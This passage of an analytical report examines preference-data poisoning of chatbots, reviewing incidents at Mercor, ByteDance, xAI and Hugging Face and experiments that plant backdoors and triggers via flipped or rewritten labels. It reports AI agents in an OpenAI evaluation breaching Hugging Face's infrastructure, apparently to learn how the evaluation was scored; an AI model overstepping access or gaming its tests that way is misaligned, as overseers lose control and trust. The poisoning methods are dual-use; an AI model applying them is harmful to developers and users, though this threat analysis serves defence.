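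No public account says that anyone altered the data, but Mercor's notice doesn't rule it out. The company wrote the notice to tell people about the theft of their personal information, and had no particular reason to discuss the state of its customers' training data there. The intruder could have changed data only if the stolen credentials allowed more than reading, and Mercor hasn't published what kind of credentials it lost.

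The apparent motive was theft. Lapsus$, an extortion gang that security researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data. Extortionists make money from files that a victim wants to keep private. They would earn nothing from quietly changing a few thousand labels unless someone paid them to do it.

The theft could still help a later attacker. According to The Next Web, the breach may have exposed clients' labeling protocols and data selection criteria, from which an outsider would learn why a developer accepts or rejects a record. The identity documents could also be useful, since sellers of rater accounts need them. Nobody has reported either use.

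Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and gave no public reason. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the breach had "cost [Mercor] Meta", and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was in early talks with investors at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October. It had therefore lost one very large customer after a serious security failure but kept growing. A vendor caught falsifying data on purpose would presumably fare much worse, but the Mercor case is a reason not to rely too heavily on lost business to deter carelessness.

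### Why a shared vendor matters

The Next Web points out that when competing developers use the same supplier, one breach can expose all of their secrets. A shared supplier also helps an attacker who wants to poison data, but less so, because each developer orders its own data with its own prompts and instructions. An intruder with write access at the vendor could reach several developers' data through one break-in, but would need to alter each customer's files separately.

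A developer that distrusts one vendor's labels can compare them with a second set bought elsewhere, but sharing also weakens this precaution. The comparison works best when different people produce the two sets. AlgorithmWatch's reporters followed traders who sold accounts on several competing platforms, so two vendors may sometimes be selling the same person's work under different names.

A vendor partly owned by a customer's competitor might have a motive to make that customer's chatbot worse, which an independent vendor would lack. Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Google and Scale parted ways afterwards, as Landymore notes. Nobody has accused Scale of doctoring a rival's data. Google's departure doesn't show that it feared sabotage, since concern about secrecy would be enough to explain it.

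### Insiders at ByteDance and xAI

The public cases of deliberate, unauthorised changes inside AI companies are useful here because the people responsible already had access that outsiders would have to steal, although none of these cases involved preference data.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company denied rumours that the interference had affected thousands of chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial models were unharmed. It later sued the former intern for about 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The interference was closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning, and by ByteDance's account it disrupted training but did not put hidden behaviour into a finished product.

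xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has blamed unauthorised changes twice. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation) told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Then on 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt in the early morning and had got around the company's usual review of such changes. It did not name the person.

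Both explanations come from xAI, which was under criticism and had an interest in blaming one unauthorised person. If they are accurate, a single employee could change what a chatbot told the public, and at least once did so despite a rule requiring someone else's approval.

These cases don't establish that an insider would get away with poisoning preference data. A change to a system prompt affects every conversation immediately, so users spotted the Grok changes quickly, and xAI could reverse them by restoring some text. A change to preference data takes effect only after the next round of training. By then the employee may have left, and the developer has to work out which of many thousands of records caused the behaviour, if anyone notices it. An insider would therefore have good reason to prefer the data if they wanted to stay hidden, but not if they wanted a quick result, as in the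 Grok cases.

### Hugging Face

Outsiders have come close to getting write access to open datasets on Hugging Face, both through publishers' accounts and through the site itself.

Publishers sometimes leak the credentials to their own accounts. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 working Hugging Face tokens in publicly visible code. A token acts as a password for programs, and 655 of the users whose tokens Lasso found had write permission. Some of the tokens gave access to the accounts of well-known organisations, including Meta. Lasso showed that an outsider could have changed models or datasets, but did not report that anyone had. Its totals also do not separate out the accounts that held preference data a developer actually used.

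Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reports that Hugging Face detected unauthorised access in 2024 to Spaces, the part of its site where people publish small AI applications. The intruders were suspected of stealing "secrets", the stored credentials that those applications use to reach other services. A stolen secret could in principle give access to its owner's datasets, depending on its permissions.

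The July 2026 break-in went further into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported stolen credentials.

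The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. In an investigation published in August 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They don't appear to have been interested in changing what other people's chatbots learn.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, summarises what its investigators later found. They identified no unauthorised change distributed through the company's software supply chain, and no write to a database from any of the machines they examined. Dubach points out that these findings are limited. An intruder may have been able to write but not done so, and examining some machines can't rule out writes from the others.

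Still, this is better evidence than exists for Mercor. Hugging Face's investigators looked for changes and published the result. The site also keeps a version history of each dataset, so an attacker who used a stolen token to edit one in the ordinary way would leave a record. An intruder with deep access to the host's systems might avoid leaving that record, so the July break-in was potentially more serious than the token leaks.

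### No confirmed case of preference poisoning

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a rater, vendor, insider or outside intruder deliberately poisoning preference data. If a public case exists elsewhere, it isn't well known. The GPT-4o sycophancy episode doesn't count because the users whose ratings helped cause it were sincere.

The closest confirmed parallel comes from email. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. As in preference poisoning, users of a product deliberately gave false labels to a system that learned from them. But unlike most imaginable attackers on a chatbot, the spammers could earn money within hours from every message that got past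 the filter, and they could see at once whether the attack had worked.

The lack of reports about chatbots is weak evidence that no one has poisoned their preference data. A backdoor or scattered false labels could easily go unnoticed. A developer that found a suspicious cluster of labels might be unable to prove intent, and could delete the labels and drop the worker without reporting the incident.

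Companies also have little reason to disclose these incidents. Mercor wrote to its experts because an intruder had taken their personal information, and the copy of its letter on the Massachusetts state website reflects the rules for thefts of such information. A vendor that found 2,000 falsified comparisons, with no personal information involved, could handle it privately with its customer. Outsiders learned of the spam in the Bulba program and of Scale's open documents from journalists.

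The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because its strength depends almost entirely on the share of attacks that become public, which nobody knows. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, ten attacks would produce no reports about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Someone who had considered zero and ten attacks equally likely should then favour zero by about three to one. If the chance were 50%, they should favour zero by about a thousand to one.

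The lack of reported incidents is slightly stronger evidence against crude attacks by raters than against other attacks. Thousands of people have cheated on labeling platforms for money, and journalists have interviewed former contractors, read leaked documents and joined the WhatsApp groups where traders sell accounts. They found people trying to get paid. A large organised effort to recruit raters for sabotage would have had to stay hidden in the same places. An employee who edited a file alone, or an intruder who altered a batch at a vendor, would not have needed recruits, so journalists in those groups would not have come across them.

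## Experiments that assume a malicious rater

Researchers have no confirmed attack to study, so they have to simulate what a dishonest rater could do. They use a script to change some records in a finished preference dataset, train a model on the result and measure the damage. The script can edit any record, including those outside a rater's own queue, so a paper can describe its attacker as a rater and still test something that only a vendor or an insider could do.

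Many of these papers also report results for poisoning a random sample of records. That baseline is often the better guide to what a real rater could do, because if a vendor assigns tasks roughly at random, a rater who falsifies a whole queue produces a random sample of false labels.

### A secret word in the prompt

Rando and Tramèr modelled their attacker on the people who produced HH-RLHF. This attacker writes harmful prompts that end in a secret trigger word, receives two responses from a model without safety training, and marks the more harmful one as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by picking random pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, adding the trigger to the prompts and swapping the labels. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

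The reward model was easy to poison. On about 2,200 test pairs containing the trigger, a clean 7B reward model scored the harmless response higher 73.3% of the time. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the training data, this fell to 42.5%, so the model favoured the harmful response slightly more often than not. At a 5% poison rate, it fell to 28.2%, close to the 27% or so that would result from reversing all of the clean model's preferences. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing unusual.

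The chatbot was much harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr gave each finished chatbot 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, roughly ten times as many pairs as it took to poison the reward model. This threshold was about the same for both sizes of chatbot.

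The gap arises because the rater's labels influence PPO only through the reward model. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reinforce it. Poisoning more data helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and putting more triggered prompts into the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels well because honest raters often disagree.

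Two changes, including a second epoch of PPO (a second pass over the prompts), lowered the threshold to 3%, or about 1,300 pairs. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%, even though the chatbot was trained on triggered prompts as often as it would be in a single pass at 6%. Rando and Tramèr think this suggests that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. But they didn't vary the size of the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker would need 24 times as many pairs in a dataset of a million.

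The other change was to poison only conversations about murder. The resulting backdoor worked well on murder but spread little to other kinds of harm. A rater who writes prompts can easily stick to one topic, so this variant is realistic for anyone with a narrow aim.

Rando and Tramèr's results depend on two stated assumptions, that nobody checks for hostile labels and that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts in the PPO stage. Both fit Bai and colleagues' description of their project. If a developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger would never appear during that stage, and the backdoor would probably be much weaker or absent.

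The responses in the data also came from Anthropic's models, not from the models under attack. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might develop differently in a full training run. For example, a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests may give two refusals, leaving the rater no harmful answer to reward.

They conclude that needing to poison 5% of the preference data "might be impractical in real scenarios". But two or three colluding raters could supply that much in a rater pool as small as InstructGPT's.

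Of the experiments here, this one is closest to a real rater's job, because Anthropic's raters had both powers it assumes. A rater who only judges prepared pairs can't carry out this attack.

### Labels without prompts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind HelpSteer3, made the same objection in *RLHFPoison*. They argued that annotators can typically change only the rankings, and that a strange word in the prompts would be easy to spot. This is right about projects like HelpSteer3 but wrong about HH-RLHF.

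The paper's own attacker only flips labels, aiming to make a chatbot give longer answers. These cost more because commercial providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Longer answers are an odd goal for a rater, though a competitor might want them. The goal also has little to do with safety, so an attacker could pursue it without making the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

The experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, an open preference dataset with about 330,000 records, and a 7B model from the first Llama family. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip in three steps. First, it searches the whole dataset for pairs in which the shorter response won. Among these, it keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, because flipping these labels does little harm to safety. Finally,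 it selects the pairs with the largest difference in length.

After PPO, the chatbot poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.10% of test prompts, compared with 57.09% for the chatbot poisoned with random flips. If poisoning had no effect, the expected figure would be about 50%, ignoring ties, so random flips had a fairly small effect by this measure. Their effect was larger on average length. The clean chatbot's answers averaged 63 tokens, against 74 after random flips and 86 after RankPoison, so random flips produced a little under half of RankPoison's increase.

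They also did more unwanted damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison. An attacker who chooses flips carefully can therefore get a larger effect while leaving less for a safety test to find.

Wang and colleagues drew the "random" flips only from pairs in which the shorter response had won. A rater can follow that rule just by looking at the two responses. The 57% is therefore a fair estimate of what raters could achieve with labels alone, if together they could supply 16,500 false ones.

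A rater couldn't carry out the rest of RankPoison. The clean reward model has to be trained on honest labels, which don't exist while raters are still producing them. A reward model from an earlier project might be a rough substitute, but the rater still couldn't search other people's queues for the pairs that differ most in length.

Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor without adding words to the prompts. They used questions containing "How" as the trigger and flipped labels only on those. The chatbot then gave longer answers than the clean one on 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other prompts. So an attacker who can't write prompts can still use a trigger, as long as it is a word that other people already use. But honest raters also label "How" questions, and their labels conflict with the attacker's.

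### The 0.5% attack on DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note that developers increasingly outsource annotation, and report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to make a DPO-trained chatbot give harmful answers. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and the same kind of poison, a trigger in the prompt plus a flipped label. PPO had needed about 5%, so DPO looks roughly ten times as vulnerable.

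Most of that difference comes from how they picked the records. For the Llama 2 chatbot, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, the ratings were:

| Poison rate | Records picked at random | Records picked by ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of the records had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. A clear effect required about 4%, which is close to the PPO result. When the records were ranked first, poisoning 0.5% was as effective as poisoning a random 4%, so the attack needed one-eighth as many poisoned records. The advantage looks smaller when measured by a clean reward model, which scores the ranked 0.5% at 2.46 and the random 4% at 3.02. It also took several epochs to appear. After two epochs, GPT-4 rated the ranked 0.5% at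 only 2.09, against 1.99 for the random 0.5%.

To rank the response pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a chatbot with DPO on the clean dataset and calculated how strongly it had learned to favour the chosen response in each pair. They then poisoned the highest-ranked pairs, where a false label has the most effect.

A rater could not carry out this attack. The attacker rewrites the prompts and labels only after the ranking, which requires the finished, honest dataset and a model trained on it. By then the rater has submitted the work. An insider with write access could do it, and so could a vendor that holds back the data long enough to train its own model.

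Even a vendor would need to know which model the developer is training. The top-ranked pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the other two models studied. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs. A vendor that guessed the wrong model would lose much of the benefit.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried flipping labels without a trigger. Flipping the top-ranked 25% of labels, more than 10,000 of them, had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. They call flipping 25% impractical. Random poisoning with a trigger was much more effective than ranked flips without one, so an attacker who wants to make a model generally harmful gains more from writing prompts than from choosing which records to poison.

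### Fake accounts and a favoured answer

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a broader set of attackers, who might open fake accounts, infect users' devices with malware, bribe annotators, or get hired through Mechanical Turk or an outsourcing company. Their motives are also more believable than a wish for long answers. A company might want a recommendation system to favour its product or disfavour a competitor's, and someone else might want a chatbot to withhold information about vaccines. Fake accounts make most sense where anyone can sign up and give feedback. Paid rating work has some barriers to entry, even if people trade accounts.

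The attacker flips labels to raise or lower the score of a chosen target, such as a particular response. Wu and colleagues measure success by the share of alternatives the target beats. With a 7B Llama reward model and a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, raised success to nearly 100%. After RLHF with poison rates between 1% and 5%, success was still between 93% and 99%.

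This is the lowest poison rate in any of these experiments, but the goal is also the easiest. Moving one response up a ranking requires much less than changing how a chatbot behaves on every harmful request. The dataset also contained many near-identical responses, so a flip that helped one helped the others too. On Amazon product ratings, the best attack needed a 5% poison rate to reach 100% success and achieved only 60–70% success at 1%. The language model result comes from a single run because of the cost, whereas the other experiments had five.

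The attacker needs little technical knowledge. Some of the attacks require calculations about the reward model, but simply flipping the pairs most similar to the target often worked as well or better. Wu and colleagues point out that this simple method is especially concerning when the attackers are the people giving the feedback. A rater could recognise a product or an opinion they wanted to promote.

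A malicious rater lacks access to enough of the relevant pairs. In the main experiments, the attacker sees the entire dataset. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only part of it, and success fell fairly slowly, but those tests used simulated robots and Atari games. If the 90 useful pairs in the language model experiment were spread evenly over 40 raters, each rater would see about two, and the other 88 would keep their honest labels.

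Wu and colleagues argue that the attack is feasible because about 70 annotators produced some 330,000 pairs, so four of them could poison nearly 6%. This shows that four people could supply enough false labels, but not that they could place them on the pairs the attack needs to mislabel. On average, they would receive only about 6% of those pairs, or five out of 90.

### Flips chosen from inside a reward model

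In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of how much the choice of labels matters, because they changed the same number of labels in different ways and used no trigger. They mainly wanted to understand reward models and don't describe a particular attacker, though they warn that an attacker could use their method as a blueprint.

They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. They identified 32 features related to safety, used them to estimate how strongly each pair taught safe behaviour, and flipped the labels of the pairs at the top. They also tried choosing pairs by the score gap in a clean reward model, without looking at its internals. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters,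 the results on a standard test were:

| Labels flipped | Safety at 0.5% | Safety at 5% | General chat at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by score gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by internal features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Random flips hardly affected safety, even when 5% of the labels (about 5,100) were flipped. A group of raters who reversed every label they were given would have roughly the same effect. Flips chosen by the score gap seriously damaged safety, but they also ruined the model's ratings of ordinary chat, which any developer would notice. Only flips chosen using internal features damaged safety while leaving the ratings of ordinary chat intact.

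That choice requires every pair, a clean reward model trained on them, and access to the model's internals. An insider could have all three. A vendor has the pairs but usually not the customer's reward model, and a rater has none of the three. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot with the poisoned reward model, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that damage to a reward model doesn't always carry over to the chatbot.

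### Why a small share leaves little choice

Papers on label flips tend to call them realistic because the attacker doesn't have to create new data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), for example, describes them as practically plausible because they don't require injecting many new pairs. Any rater can flip a label, but finding the flips that do the most damage is harder.

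Besides lacking the tools for ranking pairs, a rater has fewer pairs to choose from. The smaller the attacker's share of the dataset, the larger the fraction of it they have to falsify to reach a given poison rate:

| Share of the pairs the attacker controls | Falsified to reach 0.5% | Falsified to reach 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (one of 40 equal raters) | 1 in 5 | impossible |
| 10% (a very prolific rater) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
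| 80% (a dominant vendor) | 1 in 160 | 1 in 16 |
| 100% (an insider) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

RankPoison picks the best 5% of pairs to flip from the whole dataset. A rater who labels 10% of the data would have to flip half of their labels to reach the same total. If the shorter response wins in about half the pairs, the rater would have to flip all of those, however small the difference in length. To flip only 0.5% of the dataset, the same rater could be selective, but would have to decide on each pair as it arrived, without knowing whether a better one was coming.

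Choosing the best labels to flip is difficult even with access to the whole file. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that deciding whether any set of flips can produce a given result is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The published attacks therefore use shortcuts, and an insider with enough time might find more damaging flips than those in the experiments.

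### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or early 2024, and the newer ones in *SAFER*, from late 2024, are very small. It isn't clear how well the thresholds apply to current chatbots. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant to poisoned preference data. It also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the effect, so each doubling of the rate adds roughly the same amount of damage. This suggests that a sharp threshold such as 5% is partly a product of one training setup.

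*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a new attack, based on example answers rather than preferences, on recent models including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. However, it uses the older Llama 2 7B for the comparison with RLHF poisoning, because the published code and trained models are for that version. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence about a 2023 model but may not hold for a 2026 one. Newer models might learn a trigger from fewer examples, or their stronger safety training might leave a malicious rater with fewer harmful answers to reward.

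### How much comes from the label

Comparing random with chosen records gives a rough estimate of how much false labels achieve when the attacker doesn't search for the most effective records. In *SAFER*'s 3-billion-parameter model, random flips at 5% caused about a twentieth of the safety damage that chosen flips did. In RankPoison, random flips produced nearly half as much extra length as chosen ones, partly because the experiment flipped only pairs in which the shorter answer had won. In the DPO experiment at 0.5%, random records had almost no effect.

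Rando and Tramèr's attack is the exception. Poisoning only the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness barely helped at 5%, where the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 28.1%, compared with 28.2% for random pairs. At 0.5%, it made the attack weaker than choosing pairs at random. With a trigger, no honest labels contradict the attacker's, so careful selection was unnecessary.

Selection can also work without false labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method, developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues, that steers a chatbot by choosing which preference pairs to keep. In one test, the researchers kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to pass on sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait they teach. But the method discards about 97% of the data, so only whoever assembles the training set could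 use it.

The label-only attacks in these experiments therefore get most of their effect from choosing which records to mislabel, and raters can choose only among the records in their own queues. The main exception is a narrow target that recurs in one rater's queue, where a few malicious raters might outnumber the honest ones. A broader attack requires a rater to write prompts as well as judge responses, and even then the best evidence suggests that several percent of the data would have to be false.

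## Experiments that assume control of whole records

Some attackers can write the answer they want to reward, mark it as the better one and add it to the dataset, instead of waiting for a model to produce it. Publishers of open datasets can do this, as can labeling vendors, insiders and anyone who can alter a file before the developer trains on it. A rater who only compares two model outputs can't, although some of Anthropic's Upwork workers could edit responses for a small part of HH-RLHF.

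In some of these experiments, the researchers change only the prompts and labels, so they don't use their control of the whole record. As with the simulated raters, the attacker a paper names isn't always the person who could carry out the attack.

### Planting praise for a company

Baumgärtner and colleagues assume an attacker who can add pairs to a dataset but has no say in how the developer trains on it. The attacker wants the chatbot to mention one of six subjects, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in either a positive or a negative light. To produce the planted answers, the researchers had Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good answers from the dataset so that they mentioned the subject in the desired tone. They then built three kinds of pairs:

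- The planted answer beats an answer that lost in the original data.
- The planted answer beats one that mentions the subject in the opposite tone.
- The original losing answer beats the one with the opposite tone, which teaches the reward model that an unwelcome mention is worse than none.

The Reddit dataset, SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), received 2,000 pairs of the first kind and 750 of each of the other two, for a poison rate of 1%. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF received 1,000 of the first kind and 500 of each of the other two, for a rate of 4.6%.

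The researchers then tested how often a reward model scored a planted answer above the good answer it was based on. The training data contained no direct comparisons of this kind.

| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

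The poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pairs, at about 72% to 73%. Poisoning had a smaller effect on SHP than the result suggests, because even the clean reward model scored the planted answers higher about 65% of the time. PaLM 2's answers may be better written than the Reddit comments.

Best-of-N training then amplified the effect. The poisoned reward model scored answers higher when they mentioned the subject, and the chatbot trained on the top-scoring answers, so the mentions tended to become more common with each round. One round doubled the frequency of the wanted answers in most experiments. The attack counted as successful if that frequency trended upward and reached at least 10%, which happened in 18 of 24 cases after three rounds. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 positive cases, at least 95% of answers contained the wanted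 mention, while five of the negative cases stayed at 3% or below.

Testers would quickly notice a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker could aim for mentions on certain prompts only, but they leave this to future work. A real marketing team would want an effect of a few percent on relevant questions, and would want it to stay at that level through further training. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could achieve this.

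It does show why writing responses helps an attacker so much. The planted answers also went into the fine-tuning data, so the chatbot was already producing some of them before the reward model scored anything. The attack worked whenever the fine-tuned chatbot included the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. A rater who can only flip labels has no comparable way to make the chatbot produce the wanted text.

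This also suggests a defence. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from the poisoned chatbots. It rarely chose an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. They only simulated this defence, since they didn't train a chatbot on the clean reward model's choices. It would fail if both datasets came from the same dishonest vendor.

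They doubt that inspecting the data would reveal the poison, because the planted answers closely resemble the originals and the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't drop. That is a good argument against relying on filters that look for strange text. It is a weaker argument against counting names, since about one in 20 of the fine-tuning answers for SHP mentioned the same subject in the same tone, though a developer would have to think of checking for that.

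The attacker in the paper injects data into public datasets, and who could do that depends on the dataset. Poisoning HH-RLHF would take someone who publishes an altered copy or a mixture. For SHP, Reddit users could in principle have written the replies and voted for them before the dataset's creators collected any data. SHP has about nine pairs per prompt, so a few hundred very popular replies might have produced 3,500 pairs, though getting the votes would have been the hard part.

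### Twenty-two models and one awkward formula

*PoisonBench*, by Fu and colleagues, tests two attacks that both add the phrase "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. In content injection, the researchers use GPT-4o-mini to work a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the chosen answer in 3% of HH-RLHF. In alignment deterioration, they swap the chosen and rejected answers in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, so that the model learns to be less helpful or less truthful when the prompt contains the trigger.

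For Tesla, the team produced a pool of 14,360 altered answers averaging 68 words. Rewriting that many costs less than $2 at GPT-4o-mini's launch price of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. By comparison, a rater would need weeks of work to supply 2,000 false labels. An attacker who writes whole records would spend nearly all of their effort and money on getting the records into someone's training data.

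Results for content injection varied enormously. Averaged over the four names, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5 9B. Even within one model, the choice of name mattered. In Llama 2 7B, the attack added 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla. Larger models weren't reliably safer:

| Model family | Parameters | Average rise in mentions (percentage points) |
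| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 54.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 billion | 2.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 billion | 0.7 |

Alignment deterioration was more consistent. In the 21 models reported in an earlier version of the paper, the trigger reduced helpfulness by 21% to 58%, but honesty by less than 12%.

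Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a log-linear formula to the results:

`log f = a × r + b`

Here f is the share of answers that mention the name, r is the poison rate, and a and b are constants for each model and name. Because the formula takes the logarithm of f, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies f by the same factor. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, so the factor is about 4.2. By the formula, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

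The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. Their formula hardly supports this for Tesla, where the first percentage point of poisoned data adds about one mention in 500 answers. On a curve like this, an attack seems to have no effect at first and then dominates the answers within a couple of percentage points, which could easily look like a threshold. The fit is also rough, since the formula predicts that 189% of the same model's answers will contain Trump's name at a poison rate of 3%.

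The attack's success also depends heavily on the trigger. When the team replaced "What do you think?" with the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode", the increase in Tesla mentions in Llama 3 8B grew from 6 points to 94. The polite word "please" did no better than the original phrase. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that works well and one that nobody reading the data would find odd.

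In one variant, the researchers added the year 2024 or 2025 to the poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 to all the others. The models then behaved badly when a prompt mentioned 2026 or 2027, which were absent from the training data, and normally when it mentioned 2020 or 2021. A backdoor like this needs no accomplice to type a secret word, because the date triggers it. But setting it up also meant editing the other 97% of prompts. Unless the developer already puts dates in its prompts, an attacker would need control of the entire file to do that.

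Fu and colleagues introduce the threat by pointing to the industry's reliance on crowdsourced annotation. But a crowdworker could hardly carry out content injection, because it involves rewriting randomly selected answers across the whole dataset. UltraFeedback's preferences didn't even come from human raters. People who publish or republish such datasets, vendors who deliver them, and insiders have the access this attack requires.

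### A mood as the trigger

A backdoor triggered by a secret word only works for people who know the word. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, tried to build one triggered by a kind of message, in this case violent requests from users who sound furious. The model should give harmful answers to these requests and behave normally otherwise. They used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 angry messages, picked a varied and representative selection, attached these to violent prompts from HH-RLHF and flipped the preference labels.

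The important test used angry messages that the model hadn't seen in training. For Llama 3.1 8B at a poison rate of 1%, the results were:

| Triggers in the poisoned data | Harmful answers to new angry requests |
| --- | --- |
| One fixed secret word | 47.8% |
| 100 angry messages picked at random | 62.4% |
| 100 angry messages picked by GREAT | 71.7% |

All three models also gave harmful answers to about 24% of normal inputs, so they weren't very safe to begin with. The comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model, so the 71.7% is hard to interpret on its own. The 24-point gap between the first and last rows is a fairer measure of what the varied triggers add. More than half of that gap comes from using many different angry messages, without any special selection.

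The attacker doesn't have to trigger this kind of backdoor, because users who have never heard of it will set it off. But testers who swear at the chatbot might also set it off, and honest labels on angry prompts would work against the attacker's labels.

Dutta and colleagues describe an "annotator-level adversary". Unlike most such descriptions, this one is fairly accurate, at least for the people who produced HH-RLHF. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote their own prompts, and a furious, violent prompt would have looked like good work. An attacker would need a language model to choose the messages by comparing them, but would not need access to the dataset. One percent of the main harmlessness data is about 425 pairs, less than half of what each rater would judge if 40 raters split the data equally. The simulation still gives a malicious rater unrealistic advantages, because it adds triggers to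 violent prompts from anywhere in the dataset and uses the poisoned records in fine-tuning as well as preference training.

The poison was also hard to remove. The team tried six existing defences on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 10% of the data poisoned. The best one reduced the rate of harmful answers to new angry requests from 75.8% to 53.2%, and the other five left it above 70%. GPT-5.2, used as an auditor, found more of the poisoned records and raised fewer false alarms when the researchers told it more about the trigger, but a real developer wouldn't have that information.

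### A training service that flips labels

Many developers, especially small ones, use somebody else's software to run RLHF. Entezami and Naseh (2025) note that TRL, a popular library, has over 8 million downloads. In their paper, *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, an attacker either builds a malicious training platform or tampers with an open-source one. When a customer supplies preference data, a classifier inside the platform searches for pairs on the attacker's topic. If it finds enough, the platform flips some of their labels and trains on the result.

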